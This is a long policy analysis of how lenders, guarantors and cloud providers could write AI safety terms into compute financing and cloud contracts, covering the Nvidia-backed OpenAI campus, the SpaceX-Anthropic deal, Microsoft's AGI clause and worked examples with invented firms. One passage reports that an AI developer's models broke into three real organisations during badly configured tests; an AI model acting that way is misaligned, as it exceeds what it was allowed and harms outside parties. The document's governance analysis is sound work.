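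The guarantee on a building ends 20 years after its lease begins, or earlier if OpenAI ends the lease as its terms allow or earns a satisfactory credit rating. A safety duty written only into the guarantee would end at the same time, so OpenAI could be free of it just as it became rich enough to build much larger sites on its own. If the duty is meant to last as long as OpenAI occupies the building, it should be written into the lease.

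### What Nvidia asked for in return

Nvidia's main condition was that the campus host only its computing equipment, with limited exceptions. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* notes that this will shut out the rival suppliers AMD and Broadcom. Nvidia estimates that each generation of chips installed in the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and that the site could go through several generations over 20 years. Revenue from one generation could exceed the entire guarantee, though not all of it would be profit.

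Critics call this circular financing because Nvidia is supporting a customer that will spend heavily on Nvidia's products. Nvidia rejects the description, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. Both points can be true, because even if OpenAI pays the rent every month, SB Energy may still need Nvidia's promise to borrow enough to build the site.

Exclusivity is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to attach safety conditions to private finance. A guarantor that owns neither the buildings nor the land has obtained a long-term restriction on what a developer may install in its own server halls. The restriction is easy to check because an inspector can recognise a rival's chip. Checking that OpenAI had properly tested a model would be harder, but Nvidia could at least have asked for an outside evaluator's certificate. None of the main terms Nvidia has described concerns model security or evaluation.

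### SpaceX's lease and AMD's warrants

SpaceX, which also has a computing contract with Anthropic, made a simpler promise in its $43 billion chip lease, which is to pay the rent whatever happens. With a lease of this kind, a lender mainly has to judge whether the company can afford the rent. It does not have to consider whether the chips work well, whether customers want them or whether an accident has forced the operator to switch them off.

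That gives the lender little reason to ask about safety, and it makes a pause expensive for SpaceX, which would owe the same rent for idle machines. Lenders have still been concerned about where the chips will be, because they would want to find and repossess the machines if SpaceX stopped paying. CoreWeave's lenders collect serial numbers and seek access agreements for the same reason.

A covenant on location could also serve the public. It might require SpaceX to register the site of every rack, give notice before moving one and let an inspector check the serial numbers once a year. These terms would protect the lender's collateral, and the resulting records would show if someone had moved thousands of chips to a country subject to export controls. A regulator would have no automatic right to see the records, so the covenant would have to permit the lender to share them.

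AMD used shares to encourage OpenAI to deploy more of its chips. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, AMD granted OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price. The warrants vest, meaning OpenAI gains the right to use them, as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. Some of the vesting also depends on AMD's share price.

AMD's warrants reward OpenAI for installing capacity. If 20 million of them vested when OpenAI deployed another gigawatt, and AMD's shares were trading at $200, OpenAI would gain about $4 billion. If OpenAI's security team asked to delay that deployment by three months to fix a weakness, agreeing would postpone the gain, and the shares might fall in the meantime.

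AMD could reduce the pressure by counting a gigawatt of chips as deployed only after it passes an independent security audit. But AMD also wants to sell chips quickly, and this condition would give a competitor a chance to offer OpenAI easier terms.

### Covenants on AI governance

Some law firms advise lenders to consider covenants on a borrower's AI governance, meaning the rules and oversight a company applies to its own AI. This advice does not show that lenders have started asking for such covenants.

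No signed financing for AI computing is publicly known to contain a safety covenant. The funding conditions, covenants and events of default in CoreWeave's agreement include no duty to protect model weights, evaluate models or report harmful behaviour by a model. But CoreWeave withheld some passages from the public copy, and confidential loans may contain safety covenants.

The sanctions covenant in the same agreement offers a model for writing one. Larch could require Hillside to maintain and enforce policies "reasonably designed" to protect the data centre from intruders and, through the lease, require Quill to do the same for its models. Lawyers already know this wording, and a borrower can adapt its policies as threats change without renegotiating the loan.

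Quill could satisfy a duty to have policies by writing an impressive manual that its engineers ignore. Requiring Quill to "enforce" the policies helps, but until something went wrong, a bank would struggle to show that enforcement was inadequate. Larch would so still need its annual audit and repair deadline, and could also require Quill to name an officer responsible for security.

A borrower that dislikes the covenant can also repay the loan early and find a less demanding lender. Under CoreWeave's agreement, the borrower must pay a premium for this only during the first three years. In the first year, the premium compensates the lenders for the early repayment. It is 2 percent of the amount repaid in the second year and 1 percent in the third, which on the full $3.1 billion would be $62 million and then $31 million. A safety covenant in a loan like this might therefore last only until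 the borrower could refinance cheaply.

### Would lenders want safety terms to protect themselves?

A developer could lose the income it needs to repay a loan if it had an accident, thieves stole its models, a court awarded huge damages against it, or a government ordered it to stop. One argument is that these risks would eventually lead lenders to demand safety terms out of self-interest, just as they demand fire insurance.

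The argument works best for a loan like Larch's. Quill is the only tenant, nobody has guaranteed its rent, and Larch plans to keep the loan until Hillside has repaid it. But even Larch may not want as much safety as the public does. Suppose an accident that ruins Quill has a 0.5 percent chance of happening each year and would lose Larch $200 million of its $500 million loan. Larch's expected loss is $1 million a year. A $2 million annual audit that halved the risk would save Larch $500,000 a year on average, so if Hillside asked for a lower interest rate to cover the cost of the audit, as it reasonably could, Larch would refuse.

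If the same accident would cost other people $10 billion, the audit would save them an average of $25 million a year. Larch has no financial reason to count that saving, because a lender can lose no more than it is owed, however much harm the accident does.

Guarantees further weaken Larch's interest in the audit. If someone else agreed to cover 90 percent of its loss, the audit would save Larch only $50,000 a year. A wealthy customer has a similar effect. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) describes a loan backed by chips and a customer contract, which Bloomberg had earlier reported was with Meta and worth at least $19 billion. Meta could survive many accidents that would bankrupt a smaller developer, so lenders could expect it to keep paying.

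Some lenders to owners of guaranteed buildings would lack this protection. Perera found that a landlord at PORTS-Pike can sell a building but keep the right to any later payment from Nvidia. In his example, a bank has lent $80 million to the buyer of a building whose tenant then fails. The bank would recover the full $80 million with Nvidia's $10 million guarantee payment, but $75 million if that payment went to the previous owner. In the second case, the bank would have more reason to ask about the tenant's safety, provided it had noticed that the seller kept the right to the payment.

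Lenders can also sell their loans. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes CoreWeave's May loan as the first of its kind to be publicly syndicated, which allows investors to trade it. A bank that expects to sell a loan within months has little reason to use its bargaining power to guard against an accident that might happen in the loan's fourth year. Buyers might pay more for a loan to a safer borrower, but only if they can tell which borrowers are safer. An audit report that every buyer could read would help them judge this, and the covenant would stay in the loan whoever owned it.

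Short loans make it easier for lenders to ignore distant dangers, although the effect depends on how the loans will be repaid. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan in August that lasts about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three years (CoreWeave, 2026). Its lenders are therefore relying on CoreWeave to find new customers for the chips when those contracts end. They can tolerate one developer's failure if another will rent the chips, but an accident that frightened customers or governments away from AI in general would leave them with chips that few people wanted.

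Nvidia faces that broader risk for much longer. A disaster could stop OpenAI from paying its rent, deter other tenants and lower the buildings' sale price, all at once. Nvidia could then owe tens of billions of dollars while its chip sales were falling. So it has a stronger financial reason than most lenders to care about OpenAI's safety, but also a stronger reason to want the campus filled with chips as soon as possible.

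Nvidia does not have to support the remaining 3.75 gigawatts at PORTS-Pike, so it could still act on its interest in safety by making an outside audit of OpenAI's security a condition of its support.

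## What cloud and computing-capacity contracts allow each side to do

A compute provider contracts directly with the developer whose models run on its machines, whereas a bank or guarantor has to influence the developer through a lease, a guarantee or a flow-down clause. The provider can cut off the developer's access within hours. The contract determines when it may do so and who bears the cost.

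### The working parts of a contract

Suppose again that Hillside runs the servers in its building and sells computing time to Quill. Most of what either company can do depends on eight kinds of contract terms.

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Lists what Quill may not do with the machines |
| Suspension | Lets Hillside stop the service while the contract stays in force |
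| Termination | Lets one side end the contract, for a breach or for any reason |
| Audit | Lets one side, or an outsider it appoints, check the other's conduct |
| Confidentiality | Limits what each side may tell anyone else |
| Minimum payment | Sets what Quill owes even if it uses less |
| Notice | Sets the wait between announcing an exit and leaving |
| Exclusivity | Stops one side from dealing with a rival |

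A drafter has to read the minimum-payment and suspension terms together. Suppose Quill, an AI developer, has agreed to pay Hillside, its cloud provider, at least $30 million a month, and Hillside suspends Quill for releasing a model without an evaluation certificate. If Quill still owes the minimum payment during the suspension, Hillside can enforce the rule without losing that income. If the payments stop, Hillside loses at least $30 million for each month of suspension, which gives it a reason to overlook the missing certificate.

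A confidentiality promise can prevent a company from carrying out a duty to report. If Hillside has promised to keep Quill's account secret, it cannot tell Larch Bank why it suspended Quill unless the contract makes an exception. Secrecy also means outsiders have to guess at the terms of the largest deals. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's new contract with SpaceX would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed a price of $15 billion a year, although for about 50% more chips.

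Audit rights mostly favour the customer. Large cloud companies routinely give customers an outside auditor's report on the security of their data centres, but customers do not usually have to show the provider how they test their models. A provider would need a separate clause to see a customer's evaluation records.

The right to suspend service gives a provider more power when the contract is exclusive, because the developer has no other provider to move to. Anthropic has avoided relying on one provider. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It could therefore probably move some work if one provider suspended service.

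### The published terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Most cloud customers accept the provider's standard terms. The three largest providers' terms in force in 2025 differed mainly in how fast the provider could act.

| Provider | Suspension | Ending the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At once, on notifying the customer | For any reason on 30 days' notice, and sooner for some breaches |
| Google | If the customer has not fixed a policy violation within 24 hours, or at once in an emergency | For any reason on 30 days' notice |
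| Microsoft | After reasonable notice, or at once if urgent, and only as far as necessary | If the customer has not fixed the problem within 60 days of suspension |

Amazon had the broadest power to suspend service. It could suspend a customer that had broken the agreement, or whose use threatened security, endangered other customers or exposed Amazon to legal claims. The customer still owed its fees during the suspension. Microsoft promised to suspend no more than necessary, which protects a customer's other services, but a provider can keep that promise only if it can tell one workload from another.

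The three acceptable use policies all banned illegal activity, attacks on other computers and spam, and Amazon's also banned using its services to encourage violence. All three companies had extra rules for the AI models they sell. A developer like Quill, however, mostly rents chips and brings its own model, so only the general policy applies to most of its work.

None of those general policies required a developer to test a model or protect its weights. If Quill lawfully trained a model that could help someone build a weapon, a provider with a policy like these would struggle to name a rule Quill had broken. The provider might have to rely on a broad ground such as the risk of legal claims, which Quill could dispute. A public funder that wants providers to act on dangerous capabilities therefore has to ask them to add a specific rule.

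### What large developers negotiate

Developers that spend billions on computing negotiate their own contracts. Most of the text is secret, but Anthropic and SpaceX each described several of these contracts in 2026 filings as they prepared to sell shares to the public. The descriptions mostly cover money, capacity and exit rights.

Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It had already committed $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80 percent of that (about $414 billion) either could not be canceled or would be owed regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026)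 notes that this estimate came from an earlier confidential draft, and that the public filing omits the total.

Anthropic is committed to paying its computing providers for years, but its own customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If one provider suspended Anthropic for a month, some of those customers could switch to a competitor within days, and Anthropic would still owe its other providers.

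Customers also negotiate protection against late delivery. In June 2026, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. Under the terms set out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX had to deliver the chips by 30 September. If it had not delivered them all after a one-month grace period, Google could end the contract, or keep the chips it had received and pay proportionately less. After 2026, either company could end the contract on 90 days' notice.

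The delivery clause would be a good model for a security duty. It has a fixed date, a test that both sides can check, a short grace period and a remedy milder than ending the contract. Hillside could promise Quill that it would pass a security audit by 30 September. If it had not passed by the end of the grace period, Quill would pay a lower monthly fee until it did.

A computing provider can obtain exclusivity from a customer, as SpaceX did with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. In April 2026, SpaceX promised Cursor computing capacity and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Cursor accepted exclusivity obligations under the option, and SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion in fees if SpaceX dropped the option. A provider that wants a customer to give up its alternatives may have to pay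 heavily, and a public funder seeking a comparable restriction should expect to as well.

### How long SpaceX and Anthropic are committed

SpaceX entered the cloud business with more chips than it could use. It had taken over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and xAI's two Colossus data-centre clusters. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) cites a report that xAI was using only 11 percent of its chips' potential. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg account of mismatched chips and lag in data traffic between Colossus 1 and SpaceX's other data centres. Anthropic had too few chips. It had planned for demand to grow tenfold in a year, but in early 2026 demand was growing at an annual rate of eightyfold.

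Anthropic and SpaceX signed the contract on 3 May 2026. SpaceX first said publicly that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the chips into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments. Either company could leave long before 2029, but over the next two weeks SpaceX and its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave three different accounts of how soon.

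| Account | Wait before either side can give notice | Earliest exit, counting from 3 May |
|---|---|---|
| First prospectus, 20 May | None mentioned | 1 August 2026 |
| Musk's post on X, 28 May, taken literally | 180 days | 28 January 2027 |
| Amended prospectus, 1 June | Three months | 1 November 2026 |

Willison (2026) quotes the first version of SpaceX's prospectus, which said that either party could end the contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice and mentioned no initial term. Musk then wrote in a post, reproduced in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026), that the contract was a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter". Four days later, SpaceX amended the prospectus to say that the right to give notice began after an initial three months.

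The amended wording is the best evidence, because SpaceX made the change after the dispute had become public and repeated it in the final prospectus on 12 June. Musk's figure of 180 days also fits if it included the notice period, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. A note to the accounts in the same amended document still gives the 90 days without the three months, but it is a shorter summary and does not state that either side could give notice immediately.

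Under the June terms, Anthropic was therefore committed to at most six months of fees. At the full rate, that would be $7.5 billion, about a sixth of the advertised total, but the reduced fees at the start made it somewhat less. SpaceX's accounts show a similar gap. Its cloud agreements from the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), while the headline values of the Anthropic and Google contracts add up to about $75 billion. The difference is probably fees for months that the customers could cancel. A bank lending against such a contract should count only the months that the customer cannot cancel.

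SpaceX asked for the short term. Musk wrote that it might need the capacity back if computing became scarce, and promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies might renew at a lower, equal or higher price, or not at all. Ninety days is little time to find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion.

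Anthropic and SpaceX have since made their deal larger and longer. Anthropic's October filing describes spending of up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The filing puts the spending at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. There are now two agreements. Either side can give notice under the first from January 2027 and under the second from March 2027, so the earliest exit dates are in early April and at the end of May 2027.

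### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

Shortly after the companies announced the deal, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take back its computing capacity if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". Such a term would be the most striking safety condition in any known computing contract, but Roytburg found no mention of it in the press release and could not establish whether the contract included it.

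Nothing filed so far settles the question. SpaceX's summary of the agreements in its amended prospectus covers the price, the number of chips, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data. Neither that summary nor the exit terms that Cape Fear Advisors quotes from Anthropic's filing mention any right connected with harm. The contract itself is not public. In May, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contract. SpaceX replied that it did not have to, partly because its business did not depend on an agreement that either side could end so easily.

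The claim may still be true, because a company's summary of a contract can leave out many of the contract's terms. For now, a drafter should treat the claim as one party's public statement, not as a precedent.

The ordinary notice clause already gives SpaceX much of what Musk described, because SpaceX can end the contract without giving a reason once the initial period has passed. A harm clause would also let SpaceX act before the initial period ended, and act immediately, without 90 more days of running a model it believed to be dangerous.

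Musk's wording would be very hard to apply. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The organisations could reasonably say that the models had harmed them, but few people would say that the models had harmed humanity. If SpaceX had shut Anthropic down over the incident, the two companies could have spent years in court over the meaning of one word. A usable version, invented here for Hillside and Quill, would have to settle at least these points:

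| Point to define | Musk's statement | A usable version |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Actions that harm humanity | A listed event, such as a model breaking into an outside system or failing a named evaluation |
| The models covered | Anthropic's AI | Any Quill model that runs, or has trained, on Hillside's machines |
| Who decides | Apparently SpaceX | An independent expert whom both companies chose at signing |
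| The first step | Taking the capacity back | Suspending the affected work while the expert investigates |
| The time limit | None | A decision within 14 days, then 30 days for Quill to fix the fault |
| The freed chips | SpaceX may presumably use them | Hillside may not use them for its own models during the dispute |
| The customer's data | Not mentioned | Quill keeps access to its weights and logs so that it can investigate |

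The rule on freed chips matters because SpaceX trains models that compete with Anthropic's. If it reclaimed Anthropic's chips, it could weaken a rival and use the same chips for Grok. Even if SpaceX acted in good faith, Anthropic would have reason to doubt it. An independent expert would help, but would decide only after the suspension had begun. The contract should therefore also require Hillside to compensate Quill if the expert finds that no listed event took place.

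The list of models covered by the clause should also include those that Quill trains at Hillside but runs elsewhere. Otherwise, Quill could avoid the clause by moving a model off Hillside's machines the day before an evaluation. Hillside could not switch off the copy running elsewhere, but it could refuse to supply computing for the next version.

### The clause about artificial general intelligence

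The best-known contract term tied to what an AI system can do is in Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI, and it works differently from the right that Musk described. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, supplied its computing and received a licence to its technology. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Reaching AGI would therefore limit Microsoft's commercial rights, but it would not oblige anyone to stop a model or make it safer.

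OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, even though OpenAI had money at stake in the decision. By declaring AGI, OpenAI could keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, which had an equally strong reason to dispute the declaration. The charter's definition would not have settled the dispute, because people can disagree about which work counts and how well a system has to do it. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI's systems had to be capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. That test would be easier to check, but profit is a poor measure of how dangerous a system is.

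Under new terms that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The terms also reduced the effect of that decision by letting Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Verification would still end the companies' revenue-sharing arrangement. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods lasts until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

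Since a further amendment in April 2026, the revenue share OpenAI pays Microsoft no longer depends on OpenAI's technological progress. The payments continue until 2030, up to a total limit. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through other clouds.

The companies had good commercial reasons to retreat from the clause, since neither could plan around payments worth billions that might end the day a panel made a contested judgement. A safety trigger would work better if it depended on a narrower finding, such as whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack in a standard test, and led to a limited step, such as a security review. The parties would then have less to gain from disputing the finding. The October 2025 panel is still a useful precedent because it shows that a large provider and a frontier developer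 were willing to let outsiders decide whether a capability trigger had occurred.

### Three companies that cut off a customer

Amazon suspended Parler, a social network popular with the American right, on 10 January 2021, four days after a crowd attacked the US Capitol. In the weeks before, Amazon had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Amazon concluded that Parler could not reliably remove such posts, which broke Amazon's acceptable use policy, and gave it about a day's notice of the suspension.

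Parler sued, arguing among other things that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January, a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore Parler's service, because Parler had not shown that it was likely to win. The contract let Amazon suspend service immediately for a breach of its policy. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host.

Microsoft's case took longer because the evidence was not public. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, working with two Israeli news organisations, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. On 25 September, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services, saying its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued.

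Microsoft said it had not read the unit's data. Its reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, including accounts and internal messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the report. An earlier review, in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking Microsoft's terms. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the first article appeared, about six weeks before Microsoft acted.

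OpenAI's dispute with Cursor concerned access to models, not computing, but a model-access contract raises similar questions. On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's use of its models and proposed doing so on 12 November. SpaceX competes with OpenAI through Grok, and Musk has sued OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI cited the change of owner, not a harmful use of its models, as its reason. The proposed date gave Cursor eleven weeks to move its users to other models, far longer than Parler had.

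These companies acted on facts that were easy to establish. Anyone could read Parler's posts, journalists had documented the surveillance, and nobody disputed who owned Cursor. In the two cases that involved harm, the provider also faced intense public pressure. Amazon acted after Apple and Google had removed Parler from their app stores. Microsoft employees had held protests over the company's work for Israel, including a sit-in at its president's office. Microsoft's president publicly credited the Guardian's reporting, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the protests.

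None of the three cases involved a dangerous frontier model, and neither Parler nor Unit 8200 was a customer its provider depended on for survival. The cases show that a large provider will enforce its terms against a customer that makes up a small part of its business, but they are weak evidence that it would do so against a developer that rents hundreds of thousands of chips.

### Would a provider enforce against its largest customer?

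SpaceX could lose a lot of income by suspending service. One customer supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg has reported that the customer is Anthropic. At the full October rate, a month's suspension would put $3.1 billion of income at risk. SpaceX told the securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the chips, because computing is scarce. If that is right, enforcing the contract would cost SpaceX less, since it would lose income only until the next customer moved in. But few customers can rent this much capacity at short notice, and there will be fewer still if demand for AI falls.

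Investments make cloud providers more reluctant to suspend AI companies. Amazon reported a quarterly gain of $12.3 billion, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Amazon suspended Anthropic, it could lose sales and reduce the value of those shares. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. It owned about 27 percent of the company after the October 2025 agreement, and received about 81 percent of what OpenAI spent on delivering its services in the year that Cape Fear examined.

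An investor can also use its money as leverage. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an Amazon investment of $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain milestones. A provider in Amazon's position could make a satisfactory security audit one of the milestones. If the developer failed the audit, the provider could withhold new money, which is much easier than cutting off computing service to a company it partly owns.

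If a provider knows that a customer's model is attacking other companies and keeps supplying it with computing, the victims have a reason to sue the provider as well as the developer. This risk of liability encourages the provider to stop, most strongly after a specific complaint. Before any complaint, the provider may prefer not to know about the danger, because it can more easily defend itself if nobody told it. A contract that requires the developer to report incidents to the provider removes that defense.

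A provider that competes with its customer may instead enforce a safety clause too readily. Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil". Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the contract an 80 percent chance of surviving two years and thought the main risk was Musk changing his mind. A vague safety clause would let such a provider present a commercial decision as a safety decision, so a developer has as much interest as the public in a precise clause.

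Reputation and staff pressure can push Hillside to enforce its contract only if people find out about a breach. Anyone could see Parler's posts, but outsiders cannot see whether Quill skipped an evaluation. If the contract also makes every suspension confidential, neither journalists nor Hillside's own engineers can object when it fails to enforce the terms against a valuable customer. The confidentiality clause should therefore allow Hillside to publish whether Quill has supplied a valid evaluation certificate and whether Hillside has suspended it for not doing so. Neither fact reveals anything about Quill's models.

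## How public lenders and commercial cloud providers differ

Suppose Hillside's $500 million loan comes from Cedar, an invented federal loan office, instead of Larch Bank. Hillside is a cloud provider that runs the servers and sells computing time to Quill. If Hillside needs Quill's monthly payments, it may overlook a missing evaluation certificate. A public lender like Cedar can be stricter, but it does not run the servers and has few quick ways to act once it has paid out the loan.

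| | Public lender | Commercial cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A public aim set by law, such as reliable electricity | Profit from selling computing |
| Source of authority | A statute, then the loan agreement | The customer contract |
| Distance from the model | Usually two or more contracts away | One contract away, on its own machines |
| Length of the relationship | Up to 30 years for an Energy Department loan | From a few months to about ten years |
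| Speed of action | Fast before it pays out, slow afterwards | Within hours |
| Openness of terms | Public rules and tenders, but often confidential agreements | Public standard terms, but confidential negotiated ones |
| Strongest remedy | Withholding the loan, or later demanding full repayment | Suspending service |

### When each can act

Cedar has a reason to want more safety than a bank would, because it can consider the harm an accident would do to outsiders if the law behind its loans allows. Larch had no financial reason to consider that harm. Hillside is closer to Larch, because harm to outsiders costs it money only if it loses customers or faces lawsuits.

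Like Larch, Cedar has the most bargaining power before it pays out the money. If it releases a 20-year loan in instalments over two years of construction, Hillside will have all the money for the remaining 18 years. Demanding full repayment over a late audit would then be drastic.

A lender can also seek new conditions when a borrower asks for help. *The Big AI State*, Chen's January 2026 brief for the research institute Data & Society, lists a 5 percent stake in the mining company Lithium Americas that the US government obtained when the Energy Department deferred $182 million of debt payments. If Hillside made a similar request, Cedar could ask for a security covenant instead of shares. But Cedar cannot choose when Hillside will need help, and a developer can neglect safety while its business is doing well.

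Hillside sees how much computing Quill uses and can suspend its account on any day without going through another company. However, Hillside repays Cedar out of what Quill pays for computing, so Cedar depends indirectly on Quill, and a long suspension could leave Cedar unpaid too.

Outsiders have trouble checking either kind of agreement. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, used its legal power to demand documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The resulting staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), still omits many contract details to protect the companies' secrets. A public lender can publish its safety covenants without revealing prices, and could require Hillside to do the same with the safety terms in its customer contracts.

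### Legal limits on a US public funder

A private lender can ask for any lawful term that the borrower will accept. A federal agency also needs authority from Congress, so Cedar has to connect each condition to the purpose of its lending programme or to the risk of not being repaid. It could justify a security audit because a theft of Quill's weights might leave Hillside without a customer, but it would struggle to justify a rule about which political questions Quill's chatbot may answer.

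An agency must also act fairly and give reasons. Anthropic's victory in the California court in August 2026 shows the danger of acting before giving reasons. According to the National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the court found that the government had in effect permanently barred Anthropic from federal work without the notice and hearing the Constitution requires. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The government assumed in the memo that Anthropic could still access its models after delivering them, but later abandoned that claim.

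The court said Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding if given a chance to respond (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). The ruling left the department free to choose another supplier (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*), so Cedar could probably refuse Hillside a new loan more freely than it could bar Hillside from all federal support.

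The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the parallel designation in September. Formosa Deportiva reports that the court rejected Anthropic's free-speech and fair-procedure claims. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it found "ample support" for the label. How much procedure the government owes a company in this position is therefore unsettled. Cedar can protect itself under either ruling by sending Hillside the evidence, allowing time for a reply and writing down its reasons before it acts.

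The First Amendment limits the conditions affecting speech that the U.S. government can attach to its funding. In 2003, Congress offered money to organisations fighting HIV abroad on two conditions. They could not spend it on promoting the legalisation of prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the organisations worked with prostitutes to prevent infections and wanted to stay neutral on the issue. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the requirement to adopt the policy.

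The court said the government may define what public money pays for, but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme. It had previously let the government require libraries that accepted subsidies for internet access to install filtering software. A recipient that dislikes such a condition can usually only turn down the money.

Applied to loans for AI computing, the 2013 rule would probably work like this:

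| Cedar's condition on Quill | Likely result under the 2013 rule |
|---|---|
| Admit an auditor to the servers at Hillside | Allowed, because it concerns conduct within the funded project |
| Admit an auditor to all Quill's data centres | The rule does not forbid it, because it concerns conduct, but Cedar needs authority from Congress |
| Publicly endorse the government's AI policy | Forbidden |
| Stop criticising that policy | Forbidden |
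| Limit what Quill's privately funded models tell users | Uncertain, because courts have not settled how far a model's output counts as protected speech |

The court admitted that the line is "hardly clear", since a government can define its programme broadly enough to include almost any condition. Justice Antonin Scalia objected to the distinction itself because, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, he argued that money is fungible, so a grant for one activity frees the recipient's own cash for another. CHIPS Act grants could free cash for share buybacks in the same way.

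The protection is also weaker abroad. In a 2020 follow-up case, the court ruled that foreign affiliates of American organisations have no First Amendment rights and must accept the same policy requirement to get the money, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. A separate foreign company in Quill's group could therefore find it harder than Quill to challenge a condition.

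### Limits on European public money

In the European Union, a cheap public loan can count as state aid, which is an advantage a government gives to selected companies that could distort competition and trade between member states. Suppose a government lends Hillside €400 million at 3 percent when banks would charge 6 percent. Hillside saves €12 million in the first year. Unless the loan is exempt, the government must notify the European Commission and wait for its approval before paying. If the government pays first and the Commission later finds the aid incompatible with EU rules, the Commission can order the government to recover the advantage with interest, generally for up to ten years.

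A loan on market terms avoids the need for Commission approval, but gives Hillside little reason to accept safety conditions that a bank would leave out. A cheaper loan can support stricter conditions but needs more legal preparation. The drafter should therefore settle the safety duties before the government notifies the Commission, so that the approval covers the terms Hillside will sign.

The conditions must also comply with the rest of EU law. A government can usually require a security standard that equipment from any member state could meet, but it generally cannot require Hillside to buy domestically made servers, because that discriminates against suppliers in other member states.

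### Legal limits on a cloud provider

Hillside can use only the rights its contract gives it, and may owe damages if it suspends Quill without a contractual reason. But the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so Hillside could end the contract over something Quill said publicly, if the contract allowed it to leave. Cedar could not order Hillside to do this, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone else's speech.

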